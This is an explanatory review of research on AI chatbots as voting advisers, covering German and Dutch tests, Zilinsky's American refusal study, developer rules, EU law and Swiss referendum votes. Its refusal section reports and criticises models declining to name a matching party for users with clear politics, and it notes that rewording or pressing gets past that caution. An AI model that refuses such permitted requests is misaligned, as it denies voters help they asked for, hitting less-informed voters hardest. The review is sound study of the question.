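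Two details of the method could also affect the results. The survey's tax question runs from lower taxes to more services, and Atkinson and Saproza reversed it so that higher numbers mean lower taxes. The prompt describes the reversed scale, so if the uploaded tables still had the original numbers, Gemini would have treated supporters of generous public services as people who wanted lower taxes. That alone might have reduced how often it recommended Die Linke. The paper also lists each person's actual vote among the columns kept for the upload, although the prompt doesn't mention it and the abstract states that Gemini used only preferences and priorities. If the column was included, Gemini doesn't seem to have copied it much, because its choice matched the actual vote for little more than a third of the sample.

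### The Dutch regulator's test

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat shortly before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025 (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) explains that the authority built voter profiles, each resembling the positions of one party, from the statements of two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. It asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party that the profile resembled.

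Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien report 200 profiles per party, while Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in total, which would be 100 for each of fifteen parties.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases. For one of the four chatbots, the share was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The chatbots put D66, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Socialist Party first much less often. They almost never chose the Christian democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched the party's views.

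Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) counts fifteen parties with seats in parliament. If each party had the same number of profiles, and the right answer for each profile was the party it came from, a perfect adviser would put any two parties first in 2 out of 15 cases, or 13%. The chatbots put these two parties first in 56% of cases, so at least 43% of their first choices were wrong. For the chatbot that named the two parties in over 80% of cases, at least two thirds were wrong.

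This estimate assumes that a typical CDA profile is closest to the CDA, which may not be true of every profile if two parties answer most statements similarly. But the authority found the same failure when the profile matched the party exactly, so overlap between parties can't fully explain it.

The authority's 2026 report describes a "vacuum cleaner effect" in which the chatbots mostly recommended GroenLinks-PvdA to left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV to right-wing conservative ones. They almost never recommended parties in the political centre. The advice did depend on the voters' positions, but mainly on whether those positions were left or right. This differs from the authority's press release, which claims that the chatbots named the same two parties regardless of what the user asked.

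Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for one end of the spectrum and can fail to distinguish parties with similar views. Polls at the time had the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA as the two largest parties, which is consistent with chatbots favoring well-known parties. But the chatbots were also surprisingly likely to recommend JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with much less media coverage.

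### Local elections

The authority repeated the exercise for the municipal elections of March 2026. A 12 March headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page reports its warning that chatbots ignore local parties. Many Dutch parties stand in only one town and often do well there.

The most detailed account is *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by Beeble, a company that sells encrypted email. It reports that the authority tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. That figure needs confirmation from a better source, but a very low one is plausible because a model can't match a voter with a party it has little information about, however clearly the voter describes their views.

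Building a special website around a language model does not necessarily solve this. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)* (2026), a member of the Dutch parliament asked about reports that AI-generated voting aids were giving advice based on errors and recommending parties that did not exist. Interior minister Heerma replied that he shared the concern and named keus.nl, a site built on Claude, as an example. Its creator had already taken it offline. Heerma also wrote that no Dutch authority currently had the power to act against such voting aids.

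### Why the two tests disagree

The German and Dutch tests differ in almost every part of their design.

| | German study | Dutch test of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6,022 real survey respondents | Invented profiles for each party in parliament |
| Parties | 7 | 15 |
| Information about the voter | Position and importance on 3 broad issues | Positions on statements from two voting advice applications |
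| Right answer | Party with the highest congruence, using experts' positions | Party that the profile resembles |
| Model | Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat in 2025 |
| Main result | Same party as the expert model for just under 70% | PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases |

The choice of voters may matter most. In the German sample, few people were best matched with a small party, so neglecting small parties lowered a model's score only slightly. The expert model chose Die Linke for only 5% of voters, so Gemini could have missed all of them and still scored 95%. The Dutch test counted every party equally, so the same weakness would lower the score far more. A chatbot that never recommended the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK, four of the fifteen parties, would fail on 27% of the profiles, whatever those parties' share of the real electorate. The German score is a better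 guide to how often an average voter would get suitable advice, and the Dutch score is a better guide to how the chatbots treat people with less common views.

More parties also make the task harder. With fifteen, several will be close to any given voter, so small errors about the parties' positions can change which one matches best.

The Dutch chatbots probably had more information about each voter, since StemWijzer and Kieskompas each use about 30 statements. That would help a formula that has every party's answer to every statement, but a chatbot without such a list has to recall or guess the CDA's position on each one. Taxes, immigration and climate are easier because parties' general reputations are clearest on those issues. The German study also used only those three issues to decide which party was the correct match, so Gemini didn't need to know anything else about the parties.

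The two tests also used different models. Gemini 3 Flash came out after the Dutch test, and newer models may know more about smaller parties or compare positions more carefully. Nobody has put the same model through both tests, so the effect of the newer model cannot be separated from the effect of the easier task. Gemini's neglect of Die Linke and the BSW suggests that the problem with smaller parties, at least, persisted.

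The two tests found similar errors, although their headline numbers differ. In both, the voter's stated positions were a better guide to which side of politics the chatbot would recommend than to which party. Chatbots often recommended the AfD to German voters who suited the CDU/CSU, and mostly recommended the PVV to Dutch voters with right-wing conservative profiles. Neither test reports how often the chatbots chose the correct side, so the difference can't be given as a percentage.

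Such a chatbot may therefore appear to tailor its advice or not, depending on which users a researcher compares. It would recommend different parties to a socialist and a nationalist, and both recommendations would be roughly suitable. But it might well recommend the PVV to both a conservative CDA supporter and a PVV supporter, advice as generic as if it had ignored what they wrote. Voters in the centre get the least suitable advice, because the chatbot sorts users only into left and right.

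### Chatbots alongside voting advice applications

Some developers use chatbots to explain politics and leave it to other tools or the voter to find a matching party. Before the German election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions such as where a party stands on climate change. Schimpf told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a party has not addressed a point. Using manifestos addresses the gap in knowledge about small parties, since a small party's manifesto is as easy to consult as a large one's. The team also instructed the chatbot to attribute claims to the party instead of presenting them as facts. Schimpf conceded that a determined user can still get it to give biased answers.

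Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University helped develop a more tightly controlled chatbot for Dutch voters. It explains the statements and difficult terms in a voting advice application, using only answers that researchers wrote in advance. This prevents it from inventing a party or misstating a position unless the researchers do so themselves, but it can't answer questions they didn't foresee.

Explanations of this kind could improve the match. Jianlong Zhu, a computer scientist at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that someone who doesn't understand 10 of Wahl-O-Mat's 38 statements may click answers at random. The formula would then calculate an exact match from partly meaningless answers. In his research, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. This doesn't show that they were better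 informed, and he reported no effect on which party people were matched with. Zhu recommends that voters ask chatbots about the parties, not which one to choose.

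## Why do chatbots often decline to name a party when the voter's politics are clear?

In an American test, twelve models refused to name a party about half the time, but whenever they named one, it was the one on the user's side. The refusals therefore probably come from caution that developers have trained into the models, rather than from ignorance about the parties. This caution varies greatly between companies, and rewording the request often gets around it.

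### Twelve models and six kinds of voter

Jan Zilinsky of the Technical University of Munich ran the test for his AI Voting Advice Project and published the results in *LLM Voting Advice for Politically Aligned Users*. Each prompt began with one of six self-descriptions, then asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. Two users described themselves as "socially and economically liberal" or "socially and economically conservative". Two said they typically, but not always, agreed with one of the parties. The last two said they agreed with a party on the issues but disliked how it tried to achieve its goals. Zilinsky reversed the order of the parties in half of the prompts, in case models favoured whichever came first. He ran each of the 12 prompts ten times on each of the 12 models, for 1,440 responses in total.

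The system prompt permitted only three outputs: "Democrat", "Republican" or "I cannot assist you". The models recommended a Democrat 361 times and a Republican 339 times, and refused 740 times, or in 51.4% of responses.

| User's self-description | Recommended the matching party | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Socially and economically liberal | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Socially and economically conservative | 88.8% | 11.2% |
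| Typically agrees with Democrats | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Typically agrees with Republicans | 36.2% | 63.7% |
| Agrees with Democrats, dislikes their methods | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Agrees with Republicans, dislikes their methods | 16.2% | 83.8% |

All 700 recommendations matched the user's side. The models score 100% if a researcher drops the refusals and 48.6% if the refusals count as failures.

The lower figure is a little unfair to the models because Zilinsky lists refusal as the expected answer for the two users with reservations, presumably because someone who dislikes a party's methods might not want to vote for it. Those two users account for 411 of the 740 refusals. The models refused 34% of the time for the other four.

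The models refused to name a party 60% of the time even when the user typically agreed with one party. In a choice between two parties, someone who usually agrees with Democrats has an obvious match, and the prompt contains the party's name. A model can evidently identify the party that fits and still not name it.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, since matching a liberal with the Democrats is far easier than choosing among fifteen Dutch parties. Zilinsky also set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so many of the ten runs were probably near copies of one another, and the 1,440 responses carry less information than the same number of independent ones would. The format may also have encouraged refusals, because a model could express doubt only by declining to help, whereas in an ordinary chat it could reply "probably the Democrats, but it depends on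 the candidate".

Each model gave 120 responses, 20 for each self-description:

| Model | Democrat | Republican | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 22 | 78 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 19 | 68 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 37 | 20 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 30 | 58 |
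| GPT-4o | 38 | 37 | 45 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 38 | 47 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54 | 58 | 8 |

Refusal rates ranged from 6.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash produced at least 30 of the 41 refusals to plainly liberal or conservative users. The other eleven models together refused those users at most 11 times out of 440, or 2.5%, so most models answer when the user's politics are completely clear. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each recommended 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans, which is what we would see if they always answered the plainly liberal and plainly conservative users and refused everyone else.

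Newer models refused more often. In Google's Flash series, the refusal rate rose from 25% for Gemini 2.0 to 66.7% for 2.5 and 91.7% for 3. OpenAI's rose from 37.5% for GPT-4o to 66.7% for GPT-5.2. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

The models apparently named a party more often for users who fit neither one than for users with a clear match, so doubt about the right match doesn't seem to explain the refusals. Zilinsky also tested users who fit neither party and presented the results in a talk, *Measuring Partisan Bias and Issue Ownership in AI Models* (2026). Some of them leaned both ways, for example by being economically conservative but socially liberal. The models recommended Democrats to 42% of this group and Republicans to 34%, so about three-quarters got a recommendation, compared with 40% of the users who typically agreed with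 one party. Users who said they agreed with neither party, or felt politically homeless, got a Democratic recommendation 27.9% of the time and a Republican one 15.1% of the time. The slides give few details of these prompts, so the comparison is rough.

### How a different request gets an answer

Gemini 3 Flash refused most often in the American test, but it named a party for all 6,022 German voters in the study by Atkinson and Saproza. Their prompt, unlike Zilinsky's, did not offer refusal as an option. It also described voters by their positions on issues and concerned another country, so the lack of a refusal option may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model with a firm rule against naming parties would have refused in the German study too.

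Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually recommended a party when pressed. They call this "soft censorship", a borrowed term meaning that developers discourage a behaviour without blocking it. In November 2026, four of the five chatbots NPR tested also produced lists of candidates when pressed.

Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, had the same experience when she asked Claude for help with her primary ballot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude declined at first. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. In the mayoral race, she wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who looked as if he might reach the second round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of the council member Nithya Raman. Pratt was eliminated, and Bass and Raman advanced to the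 second round.

Chatbots sometimes refuse to recommend a party and then recommend one in the same conversation, even when the user doesn't press them. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, writes that Claude and ChatGPT often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate. A researcher who counts such a reply as a refusal would miss the advice in it.

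### Caution about votes, or about politics?

Models rarely refuse political work in general. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), models from six developers wrote about political issues in Sweden's 2026 election, and only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs were refusals. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates between 1% and 10% for five recent models on a test of whether they treat opposing political requests evenly. Grok 4.3 refused most, although an earlier Grok refused least in Zilinsky's test. A model's reluctance to recommend a party therefore doesn't reliably predict its reluctance to help with other political requests.

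Direct questions about a model's position on a contested issue are closer to requests for voting advice, and models often refuse to answer them. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) held 7,500 scripted conversations with systems from six developers. Each user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked for a view on one topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda counted any reply that took no position as a refusal, even if it discussed the topic at length.

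On abortion, GPT gave an answer and adapted it to the user's politics, whereas Google's Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. All six systems adapted their answers to the user when asked about pineapple on pizza, so they were capable of doing the same on abortion. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy. The policy need not be deliberate or written down. It can come from training examples and human ratings, from a system prompt, or from a filter that changes the reply afterwards, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

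Zilinsky wrote the system prompt for his test and included no instruction to be neutral, so the refusals most likely came from training, though the third permitted output may also have contributed.

The models' own explanations are weak evidence of why they decline. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), which asked models for forecasts about the 2024 American election, quotes the reason Claude 3 Haiku gave for declining, which was to avoid "influencing political outcomes". But the same model supplied figures for Donald Trump and refused to give them for Kamala Harris, which a general aim of avoiding influence can't explain.

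Developers also have commercial and legal reasons for caution. The New Republic reports that a Missouri official contacted Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after their chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism, on the theory that an unflattering answer about the president might be consumer fraud. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a post in the newsletter freesystems, argues that fear of bias accusations has made models less likely to exercise judgment. This explanation is plausible and would fit the rise in refusals among newer models, but no company has given it as the reason.

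### What the developers' rules allow

Atkinson and Saproza report that, before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI announced it had instructed ChatGPT not to "recommend candidates even when asked explicitly".

OpenAI's current election policy, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which the company updated on 20 October, has no such sentence. It bars campaigns from using OpenAI's products for mass messaging for or against a candidate. It describes ChatGPT as "objective by default, with the user in control" and designed not to hide facts or viewpoints in order to nudge anyone. It does not specify whether ChatGPT may tell a voter which candidate fits their views.

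The more general rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some rules are fixed and others are defaults that a user can change. Objectivity is a default that the model should abandon only when given an explicit instruction, not because of hints about what the user would like. So if a user mentions being conservative, that should not change ChatGPT's account of a tax plan. But a conservative who asks which candidate is closest to their views has made a clear request, and ChatGPT can answer it without giving up objectivity.

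OpenAI has since revised the Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. Releasebot, a site that collects release notes, lists personalization as one of the subjects of that revision.

Anthropic's rules also leave room for naming a party. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on political questions and discourages unsolicited political opinions. A voter who asks which party matches their views has solicited an answer, and Claude can answer without giving its own opinion. Google has been less specific in public. Digital Trends reports that Google says Gemini is built to avoid favouring any ideology, and that Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally.

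These commitments to neutrality don't distinguish a request for an endorsement ("Which party is better?") from a request for a comparison ("Which party is closest to my views?"). A neutral adviser could make the comparison for a socialist and a nationalist by the same method, so a developer can consistently refuse the first request and answer the second. Zilinsky's users asked "should I vote for a Democrat or a Republican", which could be either request, but a comparison is the more natural reading because they had just described their politics.

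### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a high-risk category for systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider states in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A chatbot sold as a general-purpose assistant therefore probably falls outside the category, even if many people ask it whom to vote for. A chatbot-based website built to recommend parties is more likely to fall within it, although its maker could argue that helping voters compare parties doesn't amount to influencing them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for this category until 2 December 2027.

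Other European rules apply more directly to the large chatbots. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, points out that the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, including harm to democratic processes. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks. A company could meet these requirements by improving its voting advice or by refusing to give any.

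Brazil has gone much further. In March 2026, Erikson reports, its Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice altogether.

### Should a chatbot refuse?

One reason for a chatbot to decline is that nobody can check how it chose a party. Atkinson and Saproza note that developers build values into their models during training, and that it is nearly impossible to trace how those values affect a recommendation. They worry that a company could nudge voters toward the "right" parties while appearing neutral. A model may also have information that predates the campaign, so it can miss parties' recent promises unless it searches the web.

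Errors also spread further than they would with human advisers. Miyazaki and Hall found that five models from three companies all recommended Japan's Communist Party to left-leaning voters, despite other left-leaning options. They trace this to the party's unusually open website, since major Japanese news outlets block AI systems from reading theirs. In Denmark, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for. Friends and newspapers make different mistakes from one another, and these partly cancel out across an electorate. If every popular chatbot makes the same mistake, a voter who asks a second one will only become more confident in it.

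Another worry is that chatbots could unduly influence voters. Erikson cites a study in which some Canadians and Americans changed their voting plans after talking to chatbots instructed to argue for one side. Answering a voter's own question is much milder than that, but the user can't see whether a chatbot has such instructions. Erikson also warns that advertisers could eventually pay to appear in political answers, and she wants chatbots to be required to disclose when and how a political ad was targeted at the user.

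Factual errors are a weaker argument for refusing to name a party, because a chatbot that refuses to recommend anyone can still make them. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 12% of chatbots' answers to American voters' questions could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. In two answers, Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The first argument against refusing is that it hurts the voters who stand to gain most from advice. In the German study of Gemini's recommendations, these were people with little education or political interest. Conventional voting advice applications serve them less well, which Navarrete, Carteny and colleagues (2025) attribute to complex language and rigid presentation. Soft refusals may add to this inequality. Taylor got her advice because she knew to ask about progressive groups and strategic options. Someone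 who knows less about politics is more likely to stop at the first "I can't help with that".

Refusals are also uneven. Grok 4.1 Fast would nearly always give a voter an answer, while Gemini 3 Flash would almost never answer the same voter. In the American test, Gemini made only ten recommendations, all to users on the Democratic side. All ten might have come from repeats of one prompt, but Gemini never gave a plainly conservative user an answer. A refusal looks neutral in a single conversation, so the imbalance is visible only across many users.

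Erikson thinks Brazil's ban goes too far. She would keep the advice available and have independent auditors check its quality. Her position is stronger for some elections than others. An American who agrees with Democrats on most issues hardly needs a chatbot to name the party, so neither a refusal nor a recommendation is likely to do much harm. Advice is more useful in a primary, a town election or a parliamentary election with fifteen parties, where a voter may know nothing about half the names on the ballot. But chatbots also have the least information about the candidates in those elections, and in the Dutch tests they steered voters toward a few famous parties.

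## Does a political outlook carry over to concrete policy decisions?

Giving a model a political outlook seems to change the policies it recommends, but few experiments have tested this, and most of those are small or use old models. If a model hasn't been assigned an outlook, its answers to a political questionnaire may not predict well how it would vote on an actual proposal.

In some experiments a model predicts how a particular politician will vote, in others it casts its own vote, and in others it advises another person. A model playing a nationalist politician might vote against a climate law. That is a good prediction if the politician opposed the law, but it doesn't show how the model would vote without the role or what it would recommend to a mayor.

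### Swiss referenda

Swiss citizens vote on national proposals up to four times a year, and the government sends them a booklet explaining each proposal. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models these proposals and the questionnaire from smartvote, the Swiss voting advice application. The models had no persona or other steering, so the experiment measures their own leanings.

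On the questionnaire, 66 models answered "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", which count as 100, 75, 25 and 0. Barmettler compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

Suppose a model says "yes" to a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. If a party answers "rather yes", the difference is 25 and the agreement on that question is about 94. If the party answers "rather no", the difference is 75 and the agreement is about 44.

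Nine flagship models were asked to vote yes or no on 48 referendum proposals from 2021 to 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main version of the test, which left eight models. Here the agreement score is the percentage of proposals on which a model's vote matched a party's official recommendation.

Barmettler then ordered the six main parties from left to right and, for each model, correlated a party's position with the model's agreement with that party. A correlation of −1 means agreement falls steadily from left to right, and +1 means it rises steadily. The eight models averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referenda.

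On the referenda, the models voted closest to the center, and five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte. The positive figure therefore doesn't mean that they voted with the right. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right in the referenda. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), meaning chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than half the time.

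Two of the models rejected almost all of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 approved 3 (6.2%) and Mistral Large approved 8 (16.7%). Whether a proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend voting for change more often than other parties do, so a model that rejects any change will look centrist or conservative.

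### How far to trust the Swiss result

All eight models shifted in the same direction between the two tests, which is unlikely to be luck even in such a small sample. The correlation of −0.25 is much weaker evidence because, with so few models, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.6. The models also gave very similar answers to the questionnaire, leaving few differences to base a prediction on. The result therefore doesn't establish a link, but it doesn't rule one out either.

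Reducing the possible answers from four to two lowers agreement with every party, because a model can no longer give an intermediate answer. Barmettler argues that this can't reverse the order of the parties, which seems mostly right. Using plain differences instead of squared ones in the formula left the questionnaire results almost unchanged, so the formula isn't responsible for the order either.

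A bigger problem is that the two tests cover different policies. The questionnaire is also fairly concrete. It includes a specific proposal for a minimum wage of 4,000 francs, and the models saw arguments for and against each question. In the main version of the referendum test, they saw only a short official summary without the arguments. Adding the full booklet changed few votes, although Grok's approval rate rose from 6% to 25%. A cleaner test would present the same policy to a model twice, once as a general principle and once as a bill.

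The models may also have known the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side on 97.9% of the proposals, and on 92.3% of those where the winners got 55% of the vote or less, which would be hard to do from a summary alone. Barmettler replies that knowing the results wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that win most often, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre. Barmettler also checked whether models did worse on votes held after their release, when they couldn't have learned the results in training. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, went from 80% to 75%, but the second figure is based on only eight votes.

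Memory can't explain every model's shift, though. DeepSeek picked the winner in only 38.5% of the close votes and still agreed with Die Mitte 88% of the time. Some models probably ended up near the centre by recalling results, others by rejecting change, and some perhaps because they really take moderate positions on bills.

Even the language of the question could change a vote, which a political outlook would not explain. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 97.9% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only half. Mistral approved 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh.

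Barmettler suggests that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal involves trade-offs, and predicts the same shift in other countries. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) offers some evidence against this. A model rated five kinds of economic policy, such as fiscal stimulus and trade liberalisation, in 640 scenarios that stated the effects on growth, inflation, inequality and so on. Its ratings still leaned left. This doesn't refute the prediction, because rating a policy is a different task from voting on it, but stating the trade-offs evidently isn't always enough to move a model to the centre.

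### Predicting votes in the European Parliament

When a model is assigned a political outlook, its stated opinions depend far more on that outlook than on which model it is. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models twelve ideological personas and asked them to agree or disagree with 70 political statements. The persona explained about 88% of the variation in economic answers and 93% in social ones, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. The large effects are partly a result of the design, since the personas ranged from moderate to hardline, but they also show that the models mostly adopted personas they could have resisted.

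Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested whether personas also lead models to vote on actual laws as the real members did. For 47 important votes from 2024, they had four open models play each of 710 members. A typical prompt gave the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. The model then received speeches by the groups' representatives, with the names of people and parties removed, and voted for or against, or abstained.

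The measure, the weighted F1 score, runs from 0 to 1. For each of the three kinds of vote, it combines the share of the model's predictions that were correct with the share of actual votes that the model predicted correctly. It then averages the three results, weighted by how common each kind of vote was. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.793. Predicting "for" every time would already score 0.666, because 77% of the real votes were in favour.

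Much of the improvement came from the party label. A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 when given only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the details. The models were best at predicting the votes of centre-left and liberal members and worst with those on the far left and far right. They hardly ever predicted an abstention correctly.

With no persona, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B each voted for all but four of the 47 proposals. Kreutner and colleagues interpret this as a centre-left bias because the votes most closely matched those of the social democrats and liberals. But a model that approves nearly everything will match whichever groups support the most proposals. Grok and Mistral showed the opposite tendency in Switzerland. In both cases, a general habit of voting yes or no can look like an ideology when a researcher compares the model's votes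 with those of parties.

About two-thirds of the speeches favoured the proposal, which may have encouraged the yes votes. Kreutner and colleagues tested this by replacing the speeches with ones that argued the opposite. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B approved 32 proposals instead of 43. Personas of centrist members voted largely as before, but those of members from far-left and far-right groups voted against proposals much more often. The personas furthest from the model's usual votes were the easiest to sway. Someone who gives a model a strongly right-wing role and then a one-sided briefing may get answers that reflect the politics of the briefing instead of the role.

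All of this concerns prediction. A user who describes nationalist views and asks what to think of a law is asking for advice, and the model might respond with a balanced summary.

### Deciding and advising

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, shows how much a model's own decisions can differ from its advice. It uses a simple game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the money as offered, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. A therefore makes the most money by offering nothing.

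The researchers asked the models either to advise Player A or to make the offer themselves. The second task had two versions: one described the players in the third person and assigned the model A's role, and the other addressed the model as "you" from the start. The table gives the estimated share of the pot that the models offered or told A to offer.

| Model | Advising A | Assigned A's role | Addressed as "you" |
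|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout gave away nearly half the money when it played but told Player A to give away almost none. The two can be consistent, because an adviser may reasonably put the client's interests first. But a researcher who had only watched Scout play would have expected much more generous advice. Phi 4, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 gave similar answers in all three versions, so the gap depends on the model. A similar gap could appear in policy, where a model that votes against a rent freeze might still recommend one to a socialist mayor.

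Cook and colleagues also tried to steer the models' own offers, first with 60 personas of fictional Americans that included details such as age, job, education and home town. The personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6% for each of the other six models. None of the personas had an explicit ideology, so a committed socialist or libertarian persona might still have made a difference.

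Describing the game differently worked better. When the researchers presented it as a currency trade with the same payoffs, the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. One possible reason is that the new description made the models less likely to recognise the game as a famous experiment. In their reasoning about the original version, some of them had recognised it and discussed what people usually do in it.

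Cook and colleagues also changed offers through activation steering. They computed a direction from fairness toward self-interest, using pairs of prompts with phrases such as "a fair and equitable agent" and "a rationally optimizing agent". Adding the direction moved offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward an even split, though Gemma 3 moved toward an even split only at extreme strengths. The prompt pairs all came from the currency version, but the direction also changed offers in the original game. A value extracted from one decision therefore carried over to another that looked quite different but had the same underlying structure.

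Steering was less reliable in a harder job-search task, where the model had to accept a wage offer or wait for a better one. Personas explained at most about 6% of the variation in any model, and only about 1% in Gemma 3. Adding a direction for risk tolerance made Phi 4 more or less patient, as intended, but had no effect on Gemma 3. Policy choices usually resemble the job search more than the money game because they involve several goals and an uncertain future. However, these steering tests used fairly small models, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones might be more consistent.

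### Policy recommendations from steered models

Very few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test which policies a model recommends after it is given an outlook. The clearest examples come from Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025). In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, they steered ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, with the user's views instead of giving it views of its own. Without naming a party, they entered four statements about guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, either in the custom instructions or through conversations that ChatGPT saved to memory. They then asked eight questions in new chats, including "What are 3 things we can do to improve America?"

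When its custom instructions contained conservative statements, ChatGPT recommended school choice, term limits, less regulation, and finishing border barriers where needed. When they contained liberal statements, it recommended more equal school funding, automatic voter registration, an end to gerrymandering, and investment in clean energy. None of the four statements mentioned schools, borders or energy, so ChatGPT had inferred a wider outlook from them and applied it to new policies. Asked how climate change affects the world, it gave much the same answer in both cases.

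The study is small, with only one reply to most questions in each condition. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured the share of distinct words that two replies had in common. For the question about improving America, this was 0.18 between the replies to the conservative and liberal users above, and 0.19 between two replies to the same conservative views, supplied once through custom instructions and once through memory. Word overlap therefore can't separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation between replies. The evidence for a political effect is in what the replies recommend, and repeating each question 50 times would show how often each recommendation appears.

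In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had ordinary chatbots and two experimental models write recommendations on American policies such as Social Security and immigration. One experimental model had been trained further on left-wing text and the other on right-wing text. A language model then labelled each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The ordinary chatbots' recommendations were mostly left-leaning, and those of the experimental models mostly matched the politics of their training text.

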